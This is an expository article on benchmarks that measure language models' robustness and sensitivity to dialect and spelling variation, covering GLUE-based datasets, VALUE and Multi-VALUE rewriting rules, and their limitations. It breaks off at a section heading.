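# Benchmarks for the robustness of language models to dialect and spelling variation

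## What dialect and spelling benchmarks test

Dialect and spelling benchmarks measure whether a language model still gives the right answer when a question reaches it in a different form of English. To build one, researchers take a test whose answers they already know, rewrite its text in another dialect or with typing errors, keep the answers, and run the model on both versions. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, illustrate this with two questions from the website Quora:

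| Version | One question | The other question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Where can I find ethical hackers? | How do I hire an ethical hacker? |
| With typos | Wher're cacn I fien ethical hackprs? | Hjw fo I hie an ehtical hacker? |
| With dialect grammar | Where can I find me ethical hackers? | How do I hire me an ethical hacker? |

The model has to decide whether the two questions in each row ask the same thing. The correct label is "duplicate" in every row, because neither the typos nor the extra "me" changes what the writer wants to know. If a model gets the top row right and the bottom row wrong, only the form of the English can explain the difference. Wegmann and colleagues rewrote four whole datasets twice, once with typos (GLUE-typo) and once with dialect grammar (GLUE-dialect).

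### The tasks in GLUE

The hacker questions come from GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, put the collection together from nine existing English datasets that the field already regarded as challenging, and ranked systems on a public leaderboard by their average score. Most of the text is in Standard American English (SAE), the "textbook" variety. Seven of the tasks matter here:

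| Task | Text | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Is the sentence positive or negative? |
| QQP | Pairs of Quora questions | Do the two questions mean the same? |
| MNLI | Sentence pairs from sources such as speech and fiction | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? |
| QNLI | A question and a sentence from Wikipedia | Does the sentence contain the answer? |
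| RTE | Sentence pairs based on news and Wikipedia | Does the first sentence entail the second? |
| STS-B | Sentence pairs from headlines, captions and similar text | How close are they in meaning, from 1 to 5? |
| CoLA | Sentences from linguistics books and articles | Is this a grammatical English sentence? |

One sentence entails another when anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. For example, "she plays the guitar" entails "she plays an instrument". Unlike the other tasks, CoLA tests grammar itself, so rewriting one of its sentences in dialect can change the correct answer. Wegmann and colleagues dropped CoLA for this reason.

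### Four things called noise

Text can depart from edited standard prose in at least four ways, only some of which are mistakes, but engineers tend to call them all "noise".

Someone who makes a typing slip such as "shpuld" knows how to spell "should" but hit a neighbouring key. A common misspelling such as "definately" is one that the writer, like many other people, believes is right. Both are errors by the writer's own standard, and most writers would fix them if someone pointed them out.

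Spelling variants are of several kinds. "Learnt" is ordinary British spelling, "doin" records a pronunciation, and "u" and "2night" exist only in writing, usually by people who know the longer forms. Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, reviewed popular explanations for such spellings and found the best-known ones weak. One study in that review found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who did and did not use non-standard words in text messages. Eisenstein also tested the idea that Twitter's 140-character limit forced people to shorten words. If it did, the short forms should cluster in messages near the limit. In a million tweets, however, messages with "goin" were shorter on average (72.2 characters) than messages with "going" (82.7).

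Spelling variants carry social meaning. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) showed 217 British-born native speakers pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of one word. On a scale from 0 to 100, the conventional versions averaged 66 for formality and the unconventional ones 22. Participants also guessed that the writers of the unconventional versions were about eleven years younger. The effect depended on the kind of variant. Swapping two letters in "I'm available today" cut its formality from 67 to 45 and its carefulness from 78 to 26, but readers found "2day will be better" very informal and still moderately careful. So readers mostly infer haste from a slip and a casual tone from a deliberate variant.

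Dialect grammar changes how a sentence is constructed, sometimes without changing any spelling. For example, the "me" in "hire me an ethical hacker" is what linguists call a personal dative, though it may look like a stray word to an SAE reader. Language Log's *On beyond personal datives?* quotes the linguist Laurence Horn's account, in which the pronoun must refer back to the subject. By this rule, "I hired me a hacker" is a personal dative, while "I hired him a hacker" is ordinary English for hiring one on somebody else's behalf. The construction dates back to at least 1863, the year of a letter quoted in the University of South Carolina's entry for *him* in a dictionary of Southern Appalachian English.

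Linguists have also recorded where people use the construction. The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE) is a database of grammatical patterns, or features, that rates how common each one is in each variety. eWAVE gives the construction its top rating, "pervasive or obligatory", in Appalachian English and a middle rating in urban African American English. African American English (AAE) is the dialect that many of the papers call AAVE or UAAVE, with a V for "vernacular" and a U for "urban".

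A dialect is a set of linguistic features that tend to occur together across a group of speakers. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) defines it in roughly this way and adds that speakers treat the features as options, using them more or less depending on the setting. Speakers remember that these features have long been called errors. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) asked AAE speakers in Atlanta to judge rewritten sentences for "acceptability", the standard term in linguistics. The word upset them because it recalled a long history of ignorant claims about "proper" English. The team instead asked whether the words and their order "make sense", meaning whether the sentence follows the consistent rules in a speaker's head.

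The borders between the four are not sharp. Nguyen and Rosseel warn that nobody can establish a writer's intention from the text alone, and a given "teh" might be a slip or a joke. There is also not always a single standard to measure from. Eisenstein asks whether a program that standardizes "flvr" should produce "flavor" or "flavour". English written by people with another first language (ESL English) is even harder to classify. Its patterns vary systematically with the writer's first language, so some benchmarks treat it as a family of varieties. But Wegmann and colleagues also use a collection of learners' sentences in which professional English instructors marked similar patterns as mistakes.

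### Robustness and sensitivity

Robustness means giving the same correct answer when the form of a text changes but its meaning does not. The hacker questions test this because "duplicate" is the correct answer for all three versions.

Sensitivity means detecting differences of form when the task depends on them. The usual example is authorship verification, where the model must decide whether one person wrote two texts. If one text has "learned" and the other "learnt", a model that cannot distinguish the two spellings misses a clue about authorship.

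A system can easily be robust to dialect without being sensitive to it. A program that converted every message into SAE before reading it might do very well on GLUE-dialect, but it would destroy the evidence that authorship verification needs. Measurements on real models also show that robustness and sensitivity can change separately. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 18 varieties of English and then on following instructions. Its score on VALUE, their robustness test, rose only from 43.2 to 43.8, while its score on a dialect-identification test, their measure of sensitivity, rose from 38.9 to 59.3.

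*DialectLLM* (2026) found that leading models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, struggled to identify which variety of English a user was writing. It argues that a model that cannot tell Canadian from Nigerian or Philippine English cannot reliably understand the request either. That seems too strong. People can understand "hire me an ethical hacker" without knowing that it is Appalachian, and a model can presumably match the request to its standard English equivalent without naming the dialect. Identification probably matters more when the same words mean different things in different places, or when the user wants a reply in their own variety.

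### Why a lower score matters

Suppose a question-and-answer site uses a model to send people to questions that have already been answered. If the model misses duplicates when the writer says "hire me", that writer has to wait for an answer that everyone else gets at once. Researchers call this an allocational harm because the system gives one group less of something useful. The groups are large, and *VALUE* cites an estimate that nearly 33 million people speak African American English (AAE).

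An average score does not show how a model's errors are distributed among users. Nearly everyone mistypes now and then, so errors caused by typos are spread widely. Dialect features recur in the same people's writing, and a model that handles them badly will repeatedly make errors for those people.

Many dialect speakers can switch to SAE. Eisenstein reviews a study of students' instant messages, which found that the students moved freely between formal and informal styles. But expecting speakers to switch gives them extra work, and they may lose some of their meaning. Eisenstein gives the example of a tweet that ends in "bro". Changing the word to "brother" makes the reader wonder whether it refers to a sibling or a monk.

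The demand on the model is also fairly modest. For *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems and colleagues chose only varieties that share most of their vocabulary with SAE and that SAE speakers can understand, which is why they left out creoles. They ask for dialect invariance, their term for performance that stays constant across dialects. Human readers already meet roughly that standard for these varieties.

### From GLUE to Trans-EnV

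Researchers knew well before GLUE that language software performed poorly on informal text. Eisenstein's review mentions a part-of-speech tagger whose accuracy fell from 97% on the *Wall Street Journal* to 85% on Twitter. Tweets differ from financial news in topic and length as well as in spelling and grammar, so the drop has several possible causes. Comparing results on a text and a transformed copy of it removes most of them, because the content stays the same.

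By 2022, systems had outperformed people on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark released in 2018. Ziems, Chen and colleagues pointed out that those results covered only textbook Standard American English. For VALUE, they wrote rules for 11 features of African American English and used them to rewrite seven GLUE tasks. Multi-VALUE, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in conference proceedings in 2023, extended the method to 50 dialects and 189 features. It also applied the method outside GLUE, to conversational question answering, database queries and translation.

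Wegmann and colleagues (2025) returned to GLUE to compare tokenizers, the components that split text into the units a model reads. Their GLUE-dialect uses Multi-VALUE's rules for five dialects: Appalachian, Chicano, Colloquial Singapore, Indian and urban African American English. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, used six tests more common in work on recent models, including the exam questions of MMLU and the school mathematics of GSM8K. A language model rewrote these tests into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of ESL English.

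Newer benchmarks cover more languages and tasks. Among earlier work, *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) lists DialectBench, a 2024 collection covering 281 language varieties; several Arabic benchmarks; and ReDial, a 2025 set of more than 1,200 reasoning and coding problems in matched SAE and AAE versions. Researchers still use the older tools. The DiaLLM experiments of July 2026, for example, used VALUE for scores and Multi-VALUE for training text.

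### Choose, rewrite, check, score

Under their differences, the benchmarks built from transformed copies share a procedure of four steps.

1. **Choose** a task whose correct answers should survive a change of form. Duplicate questions qualify, and judgements of grammar do not.
2. **Rewrite** the text. VALUE and Multi-VALUE do it by grammatical rule, GLUE-typo by random letter swaps and a list of common misspellings, and Trans-EnV by language model. People can also do it by hand.
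3. **Check** that the new text keeps its meaning and that a speaker might plausibly write it. For VALUE, three AAE speakers judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. In Trans-EnV a second language model compares the meaning before and after every change.
4. **Score** the same model on the original and on the copy, and compare the results.

Errors in the early steps show up only in the last one. If the rewriting garbles a question or makes its original label wrong, the model's score falls, and the drop looks just like a weakness in handling dialect.

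## Which tasks should ignore variation and which depend on it

A task belongs in a robustness benchmark if a careful reader who knows the dialect would give the same answer before and after the rewrite. In VALUE, for example, one rewritten sentence about travelling around a state ends with "and not see no resemblance". An AAE speaker hears one negation there and gives the same answer as for the SAE version. Someone who cancels the two negatives reads the opposite claim and may well choose a different label. The original label is still right because the dialect's grammar determines what the sentence means.

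### Why CoLA fails the test

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced CoLA, GLUE's grammar task, which contains 10,657 example sentences from linguistics publications. The labels are mostly the acceptability judgments given in those publications. "Maryann should leaving" is unacceptable because of its verb form, and "Kim persuaded it to rain" because of its meaning. The dataset leaves out sentences that break only a schoolroom rule, such as the one against ending with a preposition, because people learn those rules through instruction. So CoLA is about the grammar that native speakers know without being taught, and that grammar differs between dialects.

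VALUE's rules turn "She studies linguistics", which is acceptable in SAE, into "She study linguistics", which an AAE speaker would accept and a linguist writing about SAE would mark as an error. Both judgments are defensible, but the label can match only one. A label can also be wrong for AAE when the rules leave a sentence unchanged. Suppose a textbook lists "She happy" as unacceptable because the verb is missing. The rules have no "is" to remove, so the sentence keeps that label even though it is ordinary AAE.

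Ziems and colleagues included CoLA in VALUE anyway and kept its labels. They tested RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of Google's language model BERT. After training on SAE, it scored 56.3 on the original sentences and 55.6 on the AAE copy, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. It is hard to tell whether the small drop reflects robustness, because a model is marked right for accepting "She study linguistics" whether it knows AAE grammar or overlooks the missing ending. A model that spots the missing ending and calls the sentence unacceptable is marked wrong.

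For tasks other than CoLA, the team built gold sets of items that AAE speakers had confirmed or written. They left CoLA out because they could not say how an annotator should translate an ungrammatical SAE sentence into an ungrammatical AAE one.

Dialect probably affects some of CoLA's original labels too. Warstadt and colleagues showed 200 of the sentences to five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, and the majority verdict contradicted the label on 13% of them. They attributed about two percentage points of that to scanning errors and the rest to missing context or to differences between the students' dialects and the original author's. An acceptability test for AAE or any other dialect would therefore need new judgements from speakers of that dialect.

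### Tasks dropped for other reasons

Wegmann and colleagues started with the eight GLUE tasks that BERT's creators had used and ended with four. CoLA was the only one they removed because of language variation.

STS-B, in which a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning, easily passes the careful-reader test. But its answers are points on a scale, and the team wanted tasks with fixed categories. They also planned to run logistic regression on each task, a simple statistical classifier that they hoped would predict each tokenizer's performance with little compute.

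RTE, an entailment task with only 2,500 training examples, gave unstable results. Its scores had a standard deviation of .04, or four percentage points. The team trained one model per tokenizer, and some of the differences they wanted to measure were far smaller than that. For example, tokenizers built from three different text collections scored within 0.4 points of each other on the final four tasks. Ziems and colleagues kept RTE in VALUE and found, oddly, that RoBERTa trained on SAE did better on the AAE copy (67.8) than on the original (66.4). They also suspect that the small dataset is the cause.

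MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, had the opposite problem, because its scores hardly changed with the tokenizer, even when the vocabulary had only 500 tokens. Its training set was also small, and dropping it makes sense in a study that compares tokenizers. But dropping a task because its scores don't vary means that the average over the remaining tasks will tend to overstate how much tokenizers matter for language understanding in general. VALUE also leaves out MRPC, but only because the corpus is proprietary.

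That left SST-2 (sentiment), QQP (duplicate questions), MNLI (entailment) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). Each has at least 67,000 training examples.

### Five tasks that depend on form

The same sentence can test a model's robustness to variation or its sensitivity to it, depending on the question. A learner of English wrote "Chernobyl accident, happened in 1986, was a nuclear reactor accident." The missing "The" is irrelevant if the model is asked when the accident happened, but the model should point it out if asked what mistakes the writer made.

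Wegmann and colleagues put together five tasks in which the answer should depend on form:

| Task | What the model must decide | Labels | Items for training / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship verification | Did one person write both texts? | Same author or different authors | 40,800 / 4,800 pairs |
| Author change (PAN) | Does the author change between two consecutive paragraphs? | Change or no change | 18,000 / 4,000 pairs |
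| Register (CORE) | What kind of web text is this? | Eight, including narrative, opinion, how-to and lyrical | 30,000 / 5,000 |
| Learner errors (NUCLE) | Which errors does the sentence contain? | 27 error types; a sentence can have several or none | About 21,600 / 2,700 |
| Dialect | Which variety is the sentence in? | Five dialects or SAE | 50,000 / 5,000 |

The team built its own authorship dataset from sources such as product reviews, fan fiction, mailing lists and Reddit. In one pair of messages by the same author, both open with "Hi," and then describe setting up a piece of software.

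PAN, from a 2024 competition, uses paragraphs from Reddit. The team chose its hardest version, in which both paragraphs are on the same topic, so a model cannot use a change of topic to detect a change of author. In one pair about the police, one writer uses "gonna" and "gotta", and the other misspells "sheriffs" as "sherriffs".

A register is the kind of language used in a particular situation or for a particular purpose, such as a recipe or an interview. CORE originally had 56 register labels, but these proved too hard for the small models in the study, so the team kept eight of the main ones. They also cut long texts into pieces of at most 250 words and repeated texts from rare registers up to ten times.

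NUCLE, a collection of learner writing marked by English instructors, has about 22,000 sentences with errors. The team added 5,000 sentences without errors, so a model that treats every sentence as wrong will make mistakes.

### Recognizing a dialect or recognizing the rules

The dialect task reuses sentences from GLUE-dialect, so a program generated its non-standard English. One item, "What the best things to do in Hong Kong one?", is labeled Colloquial Singapore English. A model could learn to give that label to questions that end in a stray "one" without learning much about how Singaporeans write. If the program makes different mistakes for different dialects, a model could also use those mistakes as clues.

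The small BERT models in the study scored about 89 out of 100 on this task, which shows they can detect the output of the rewriting rules. The task is useful for comparing tokenizers, because a tokenizer that obscures the traces those rules leave will score worse. But the score is weak evidence that a model would recognize a real speaker of Singapore English. Testing that would require running the trained classifier on text that Singaporeans wrote.

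Some labels may also be wrong. The rewriting program, Multi-VALUE, has strict formatting requirements, and when it failed on an item, the team kept the original text. This happened in 3% to 18% of items, depending on the GLUE task. If any of those items were given a dialect label in the dialect task, they are mislabeled SAE sentences.

*DIALECTBENCH* includes a dialect identification task that does not depend on rewriting rules. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) gathered existing datasets for Arabic, Greek, Portuguese, English, Spanish and Swiss German, and trained a separate classifier for each. A multilingual version of BERT scored 90 for British English and 88 for North American English. Those scores are close to the ones for the rule-written dialects, but the task is different. British and American English are national standards with many spelling differences, so a single "colour" may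 be enough to tell them apart. The labels do not include AAE or Singapore English.

Painter and colleagues took their dialect-identification test from the English part of this task. They list a third label, generic English, which is useful because many sentences could come from either country. When they adapted Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to Indian English with several training methods, three of the methods led to exactly the same score, 13.02%. Random guessing among three labels should get about a third right. The model was probably giving the same answer to nearly every item, in which case the score is weak evidence about whether it can tell the varieties apart.

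### Tasks that mix content and form

Wegmann and colleagues point out that few tasks depend only on content or only on form. Someone who writes "cooool" instead of "cool" usually sounds more enthusiastic, so the spelling is evidence about sentiment. If a program changed it to "cool", a clearly positive review would stay positive, but a mixed one might become harder to classify.

Topic words help identify authors, because someone who asks about mail servers in one message is fairly likely to mention them in another. The authorship dataset may contain even less relevant clues, such as how a website encodes apostrophes and spaces. PAN removes more of these clues, so it is probably the better test of whether a model is sensitive to how people write.

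The team had also planned to include tasks on predicting a writer's age and location, since both are known to affect language. They trained logistic regression models on these tasks and found that the most influential words were mainly content words. Such a model can place a writer in Boston because the text mentions Boston, without learning anything about how Bostonians write, so the team dropped both tasks.

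Other benchmark builders could copy this check, because it takes little compute and its results are easy to interpret. But it can only rule tasks out. The logistic regression used which tokens were present and ignored their order, so a larger model might pick up clues about content that the check missed.

### Limits inherited from GLUE

A transformed copy keeps the faults of the original dataset. The film-review sentences in SST-2, for example, are all in lower case, with the punctuation split from the words. Wegmann and colleagues warn that this might affect their results. A drop in performance on the dialect copy of SST-2 therefore measures the effect of dialect grammar on text that already looks unusual.

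Models trained on GLUE's tasks also have little room left to improve on them. In the VALUE experiments, RoBERTa scored 94.6 on the original SST-2, 92.8 on QNLI and 90.9 on QQP. Such high scores are less of a problem for a robustness test than for a leaderboard, because they can still fall a long way when the dialect or spelling changes, but they do make strong models harder to tell apart.

Small models that have not trained on the tasks are far from saturation. Painter and colleagues tested three on GLUE before adapting them to any dialect. Qwen3-8B scored 68.4, Gemma-3-4B 62.8 and Llama-3.1-8B 52.9. The risk with such models is that they score too close to chance. On a task with two equally common labels, guessing gets 50% right, so the score of a model that starts near that level can barely fall. A small drop on dialect text may only mean that the model could not do the task in SAE either.

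The evidence that GLUE's answers were in models' training data is indirect. GLUE's organizers withhold only the test set labels, and Wegmann and colleagues scored their models on the development sets, whose labels anyone can download. A large web crawl used for training could easily have included those labels. Faisal and colleagues avoided a full evaluation of large language models because they worried about this kind of contamination, but they did not measure it, and they were concerned about dialect datasets other than GLUE.

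A model that has memorized the original items can answer them from memory but has to work out the rewritten ones. The resulting gap in scores would look like a weakness in handling dialect. The risk is smaller for the BERT models in the tokenizer study, which the team trained from scratch on a modest amount of text, though some of it came from web pages.

### Which part of an item changes

Many test items have two parts, such as a question and a passage, and rewriting one part tests something different from rewriting both.

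In DialectBench's question-answering task, the question varies but the passage containing the answer stays the same. The questions are speech-recognition transcripts of speakers of 11 varieties of English asking the same questions aloud. This resembles the common situation of someone asking in their own variety about a document in standard English. But Faisal and colleagues caution that the scores mainly reflect accents and transcription errors, so they are less informative about dialect grammar.

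GLUE-dialect and GLUE-typo can change both questions in a pair. In the hacker example, both dialect versions gain the word "me", so they still look alike, and a model that relies on matching words may hardly be affected. Random typos make the questions less alike, because "hackprs" in one no longer matches "hacker" in the other. Rewriting both questions instead of one may therefore make the dialect test easier and the typo test harder. On a real question-and-answer site, a new question in dialect would often have to match an older one in SAE, which is closer to rewriting one.

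To study individual AAE features in MNLI, Ziems and colleagues left the first sentence of each pair in SAE and added one feature at a time to the second. If the model then went from a right answer to a wrong one, they knew which feature had caused the change.

They also rewrote the training data, which changes the question again. These are RoBERTa's scores on SST-2:

| Training text | Score on SAE | Score on synthetic AAE |
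|---|---|---|
| SAE | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| Synthetic AAE | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Both | 94.8 | 93.9 |

The first row shows how well a skill learned in SAE carries over to AAE, which is what matters to an AAE speaker using an ordinary model. The other rows show how much a model can improve with AAE examples. The same rules were used to generate the training and test text, so some of the improvement may come from learning the rules. Scores on the gold set also rose, from 92.0 with SAE training to 93.2 with training on both dialects. But 404 of the 592 SST-2 items in that set are rule-generated sentences that speakers had approved, so the gain does not fully rule out that explanation.

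The amount of rewriting also differs between tasks. In VALUE, the rules removed an auxiliary verb such as "is" in 42% of QNLI items but only 2% of QQP items. They swapped in AAE vocabulary or spellings in 81% of RTE items and 2% of STS-B items. A smaller drop in score on STS-B could therefore mean that the task is easier in dialect or that less of it is in dialect.

Similarly, the items that Multi-VALUE failed to rewrite make the reported drop in GLUE-dialect scores smaller. If 18% of a task stays in SAE and the model loses five points on the rest, the reported drop is 4.1 points.

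## Rewriting grammar by rule

A rule for rewriting grammar consists of a condition and an edit. The program parses the sentence, working out each word's part of speech and which other word it depends on, and applies the edit only if the parse meets the condition.

For "He doesn't have a camera", an AAE speaker could say "He don't have no camera", where two negative words express a single negation, a pattern linguists call negative concord. To produce it for VALUE, Ziems and colleagues used the parser spaCy, which should link "n't" to "have" as its negation and "camera" to "have" as its object. AAE allows the extra negative only on an indefinite noun, so the program checks that the object has no determiner except "a" or "an" and is not a name or a pronoun. "A camera" passes, and "a" becomes "no". The objects in "He doesn't have the camera" and "He doesn't have it" fail, so they stay the same.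 A separate rule about verb endings changes "doesn't" to "don't".

Rewriting grammar takes more than searching for words and replacing them, because the same word can have different grammatical roles. In Multi-VALUE, Ziems and colleagues give the example of "her", which is an object in "give it to her" (like "him") and a possessive in "her cart" (like "his"). A rule that changes only possessives needs the parse to distinguish the two.

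### VALUE's rules for AAE

VALUE's 11 features come from linguists' descriptions of AAE. The team chose features that linguists had documented across regions and generations.

| Feature | SAE | AAE | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped auxiliaries | We are better than before | We better than before | "Is" or "are" where SAE would allow a contraction; some other auxiliaries |
| "Done" and "been" | I had written it | I done wrote it | "Have" with a participle, or a past tense with a time phrase |
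| "Ass" constructions | I divorced him | I divorced his ass | Pronoun objects, and adjectives that have degrees ("a cold-ass day") |
| Existential "it" or "dey" | There is some milk in the fridge | It's some milk in the fridge | "There" used to say that something exists |
| Future "gon" and "finna" | You will understand | You gon understand | Future markers, by simple word swap |
| "Got" for "have" | I have a bike | I got a bike | Present-tense "have" or "has" with an object |
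| Uninflected verbs | She studies linguistics | She study linguistics | Regular present and past verbs |
| Negative concord | He doesn't have a camera | He don't have no camera | Negated verb with an indefinite object |
| Negative inversion | Nobody can hear you | Can't nobody hear you | Negative subject at the start of a clause |
| Null genitive | Rolanda's bed | Rolanda bed | Any possessive ending |
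| Dropped relative pronoun | people who don't want to go | people don't want to go | "Who" or "that" introducing a relative clause |

Some of these conditions are much more careful than others. The one for dropping "is" relies on a pattern linguists have known about for decades, which is that AAE speakers can leave the verb out roughly where SAE speakers can contract it. SAE speakers can say "He's a teacher", so AAE speakers can say "He a teacher". Nobody contracts the "is" at the end of "I know what he is", and AAE speakers don't drop it there either.

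The null-genitive rule, by contrast, deletes every possessive ending. The rule for "done" and "been" picks one at random, with equal probability, although "done" marks an action as completed and "been" puts it in the distant past. "I ate yesterday" may therefore become "I been ate yesterday", which puts a meal eaten yesterday in the distant past.

VALUE's grammar rules also apply nearly everywhere they can, because Ziems and colleagues wanted a stress test. No speaker talks like that, and the researchers warn that the result may look exaggerated. But VALUE lacks some well-known features, such as the "be" that marks something as habitual. AAE speakers who checked its output suggested this "be" in "Guatemala be accepting the Pet passport".

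### A dictionary learned from tweets

VALUE changes words as well as grammar. The team knew of no comprehensive AAE dictionary, so they built one from TwitterAAE, a public collection of tweets. They first trained a word-embedding model, which represents each word as a vector (here a list of 200 numbers) and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts.

They then took ten pairs of spellings from earlier research: the/tha, with/wit, getting/gettin, just/jus, and/nd, making/makin, when/wen, looking/lookin, something/somethin and going/goin. For each pair they subtracted the vector of the AAE form, y, from the vector of the SAE form, x, and averaged the differences:

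c = Σ(x − y) / |S|

S is the list of pairs, so |S| is ten. The average, c, is a direction in the space of word vectors. Moving a word's vector along c is meant to change the word's dialect without changing its meaning.

To find new pairs, the team computed the same difference for other word pairs and measured the cosine of the angle between that difference and c. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The team ranked the pairs by cosine and set the cut-off at the bottom quartile of the seed pairs' cosines, which left 2,460 pairs. The method does not separately test whether two words mean the same thing, and it let through pairs such as "mom" and "gramps". The team removed 472 of these by hand and kept 1,988.

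The seed pairs are all respellings, and half of them only drop the "g" from "-ing". People of many backgrounds write "jus" and "goin" online, so the vector c probably points from edited to casual spelling as much as from SAE to AAE. The finished dictionary does contain vocabulary, such as "homeboy" for "brother" and "dope" for "rad", but it also has "prolly" for "probably" and "r" for "are". A model that does badly on VALUE may therefore have trouble with internet spelling. To separate this from trouble with AAE grammar, the team also made a copy of the data using only the grammar rules.

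The program runs the dictionary after the grammar rules, because the parser needs SAE text to work on. It replaces every word it finds in the dictionary, whatever the context, and where there are several AAE forms it picks one at random with equal probability. This goes wrong in several ways:

- In one MNLI item, "the right church" became "the rite church", which suggests a ceremony.
- In another, a street named Back Lane became "Bacc Lane".
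- The five options for "probably" include "def" and "deff", which normally stand for "definitely". A "probably" therefore has a 40% chance of turning into near-certainty, which could easily change the answer to an entailment question.

Such mistakes matter because the dictionary changed 69% of MNLI items, while negative concord changed 4%. The AAE speakers who judged VALUE's rules saw sentences with only the grammar changes, so they did not check the dictionary's changes, which were the most frequent kind of edit.

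### From 11 features to 189

Multi-VALUE applies the same method to 50 dialects. Its features come from eWAVE, the atlas of English grammar, which lists 235 features in 12 categories. Ziems and colleagues wrote rules for 189 of them. For each category, the table gives the number of features in eWAVE and one of the team's examples.

| Category | Features in eWAVE | SAE | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
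| Pronouns | 47 | Who came? | Who-all came? |
| Noun phrases | 40 | It's only five miles away. | It's only five mile away. |
| Tense and aspect | 33 | She has just sold the boat. | She's after selling the boat. |
| Modal verbs | 7 | We could do that. | We might could do that. |
| Verb forms | 26 | He caught the ball. | He catched the ball. |
| Negation | 16 | He didn't come. | He never came. |
| Agreement | 15 | He speaks English. | He speak English. |
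| Relative clauses | 15 | the man who painted my house | the man what painted my house |
| Complement clauses | 11 | They were allowed to call her. | They were allowed call her. |
| Adverbial clauses | 5 | There's nothing wrong with this box though. | There's nothing wrong with this box, but. |
| Adverbs and prepositions | 7 | I'm going to town. | I'm going town. |
| Discourse and word order | 13 | I drive to town every Saturday. | To town every Saturday I drive. |

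Several of these rules rebuild the sentence. Colloquial Singapore English has a passive formed with "give", which turns "John was scolded by his boss" into "John give his boss scold". The rule applies only if the main verb is a past participle, the sentence has a passive subject, and a "by" phrase says who did it. The program then builds the new sentence in four steps:

1. Take the passive subject: "John".
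2. Add the verb "give": "John give".
3. Add the person from the "by" phrase: "John give his boss".
4. Add the main verb in its base form: "John give his boss scold".

"John was scolded" would stay as it is, because it doesn't say who did the scolding.

Some of the 46 features without a rule depend on information that SAE does not supply. For example, some varieties have separate pronouns for groups of two, three, and four or more people, but an SAE sentence with "they" may not show the size of the group. Multi-VALUE still has rules for at least 80% of the features that eWAVE records in each of the 50 dialects.

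Multi-VALUE leaves out vocabulary, on the grounds that word choice does not follow systematic rules and that many dialects have too little text to learn a dictionary from. Its Singapore English therefore has no "lah", the particle that outsiders are most likely to know. For urban AAE, Multi-VALUE implements 118 grammatical features and no dictionary, while VALUE has 11 features and nearly 2,000 word pairs, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

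### How often a rule applies

VALUE's rules apply almost whenever they can, but Multi-VALUE gives each rule a probability that depends on the dialect. The probability comes from eWAVE's rating of how common the feature is:

| eWAVE rating | Meaning | Chance that the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| B | Neither pervasive nor extremely rare | 60% |
| C | Exists, but extremely rare | 30% |
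| D | Known to be absent | 0% |
| ? | No information | 0% |

The "give" passive is rated A in Colloquial Singapore English and is rare in Philippine English and the English of Tristan da Cunha. The program therefore converts every suitable passive for Singapore English, about three in ten for the other two dialects, and none for the remaining 47.

These percentages come from the *Introduction* to eWAVE, where Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret use 1, 0.6 and 0.3 as weights for summarizing how pervasive a feature is across varieties. If one variety rates a feature A, one rates it B and two rate it C, its pervasiveness is (1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4, or 55%. The editors say that these weights are only one of many possible choices and need further testing. They did not present the weights as the share of occasions on which a speaker uses the feature. As a usage rate, 30% seems far too high for something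 "extremely rare", and 100% treats a feature that speakers merely use a lot as obligatory.

The ratings are mostly expert judgments, and Kortmann and colleagues note that many varieties have little or no text to check them against. They add that one profile for all of India is unlikely to fit any particular group of Indian speakers.

A zero can also mean either that a dialect lacks a feature or that it is unknown whether the dialect has it. In eWAVE, Chicano English has a D, for absent, for a-prefixing, as in "Where are you a-goin?", so Multi-VALUE is right to leave it out. Unmarked past forms, as in "They come and joined us", have a question mark, for unknown. Multi-VALUE leaves those out too, though Chicano speakers may well use them.

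### Singapore English and Chicano English

The density of dialect features varies widely with these probabilities. Suppose a sentence has three places where a rule could apply, each for a different feature. If all three features are rated A for the dialect, the program always makes all three changes. If they are all rated C, it makes 0.9 changes on average and leaves the sentence in SAE 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

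Colloquial Singapore English is one of the denser dialects in Multi-VALUE, which has 67 features for it, many of them rated A. In one of the team's examples, "The cake that John buys is always very nice to eat" becomes "The cake John buy one always very nice to eat". The new sentence drops "that", the verb ending and "is", and adds "one" to mark the relative clause. The team suspects that its models had trouble with the dialect largely because this "one" and dropped prepositions are frequent.

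Multi-VALUE has only 30 features for Chicano English, and few of the pervasive ones differ from Standard American English. The Chicano English rules changed 22% of 7,983 questions from CoQA, a conversational question-answering dataset, while the Indian English rules changed 85%. Multi-VALUE does not report the same count for Singapore English.

The number of features matters less than how common they are. Appalachian English has 65, almost as many as Singapore English, but of the two, Ziems and colleagues describe Singapore English as distant from SAE and full of obligatory features. A benchmark that reports a small drop for Chicano English and a large one for Singapore English has partly measured how much of the text the program changed. This need not be a flaw, since some dialects are further from SAE than others, but the size of the difference depends on weights that nobody had tested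 for this purpose.

### Too dense and too sparse

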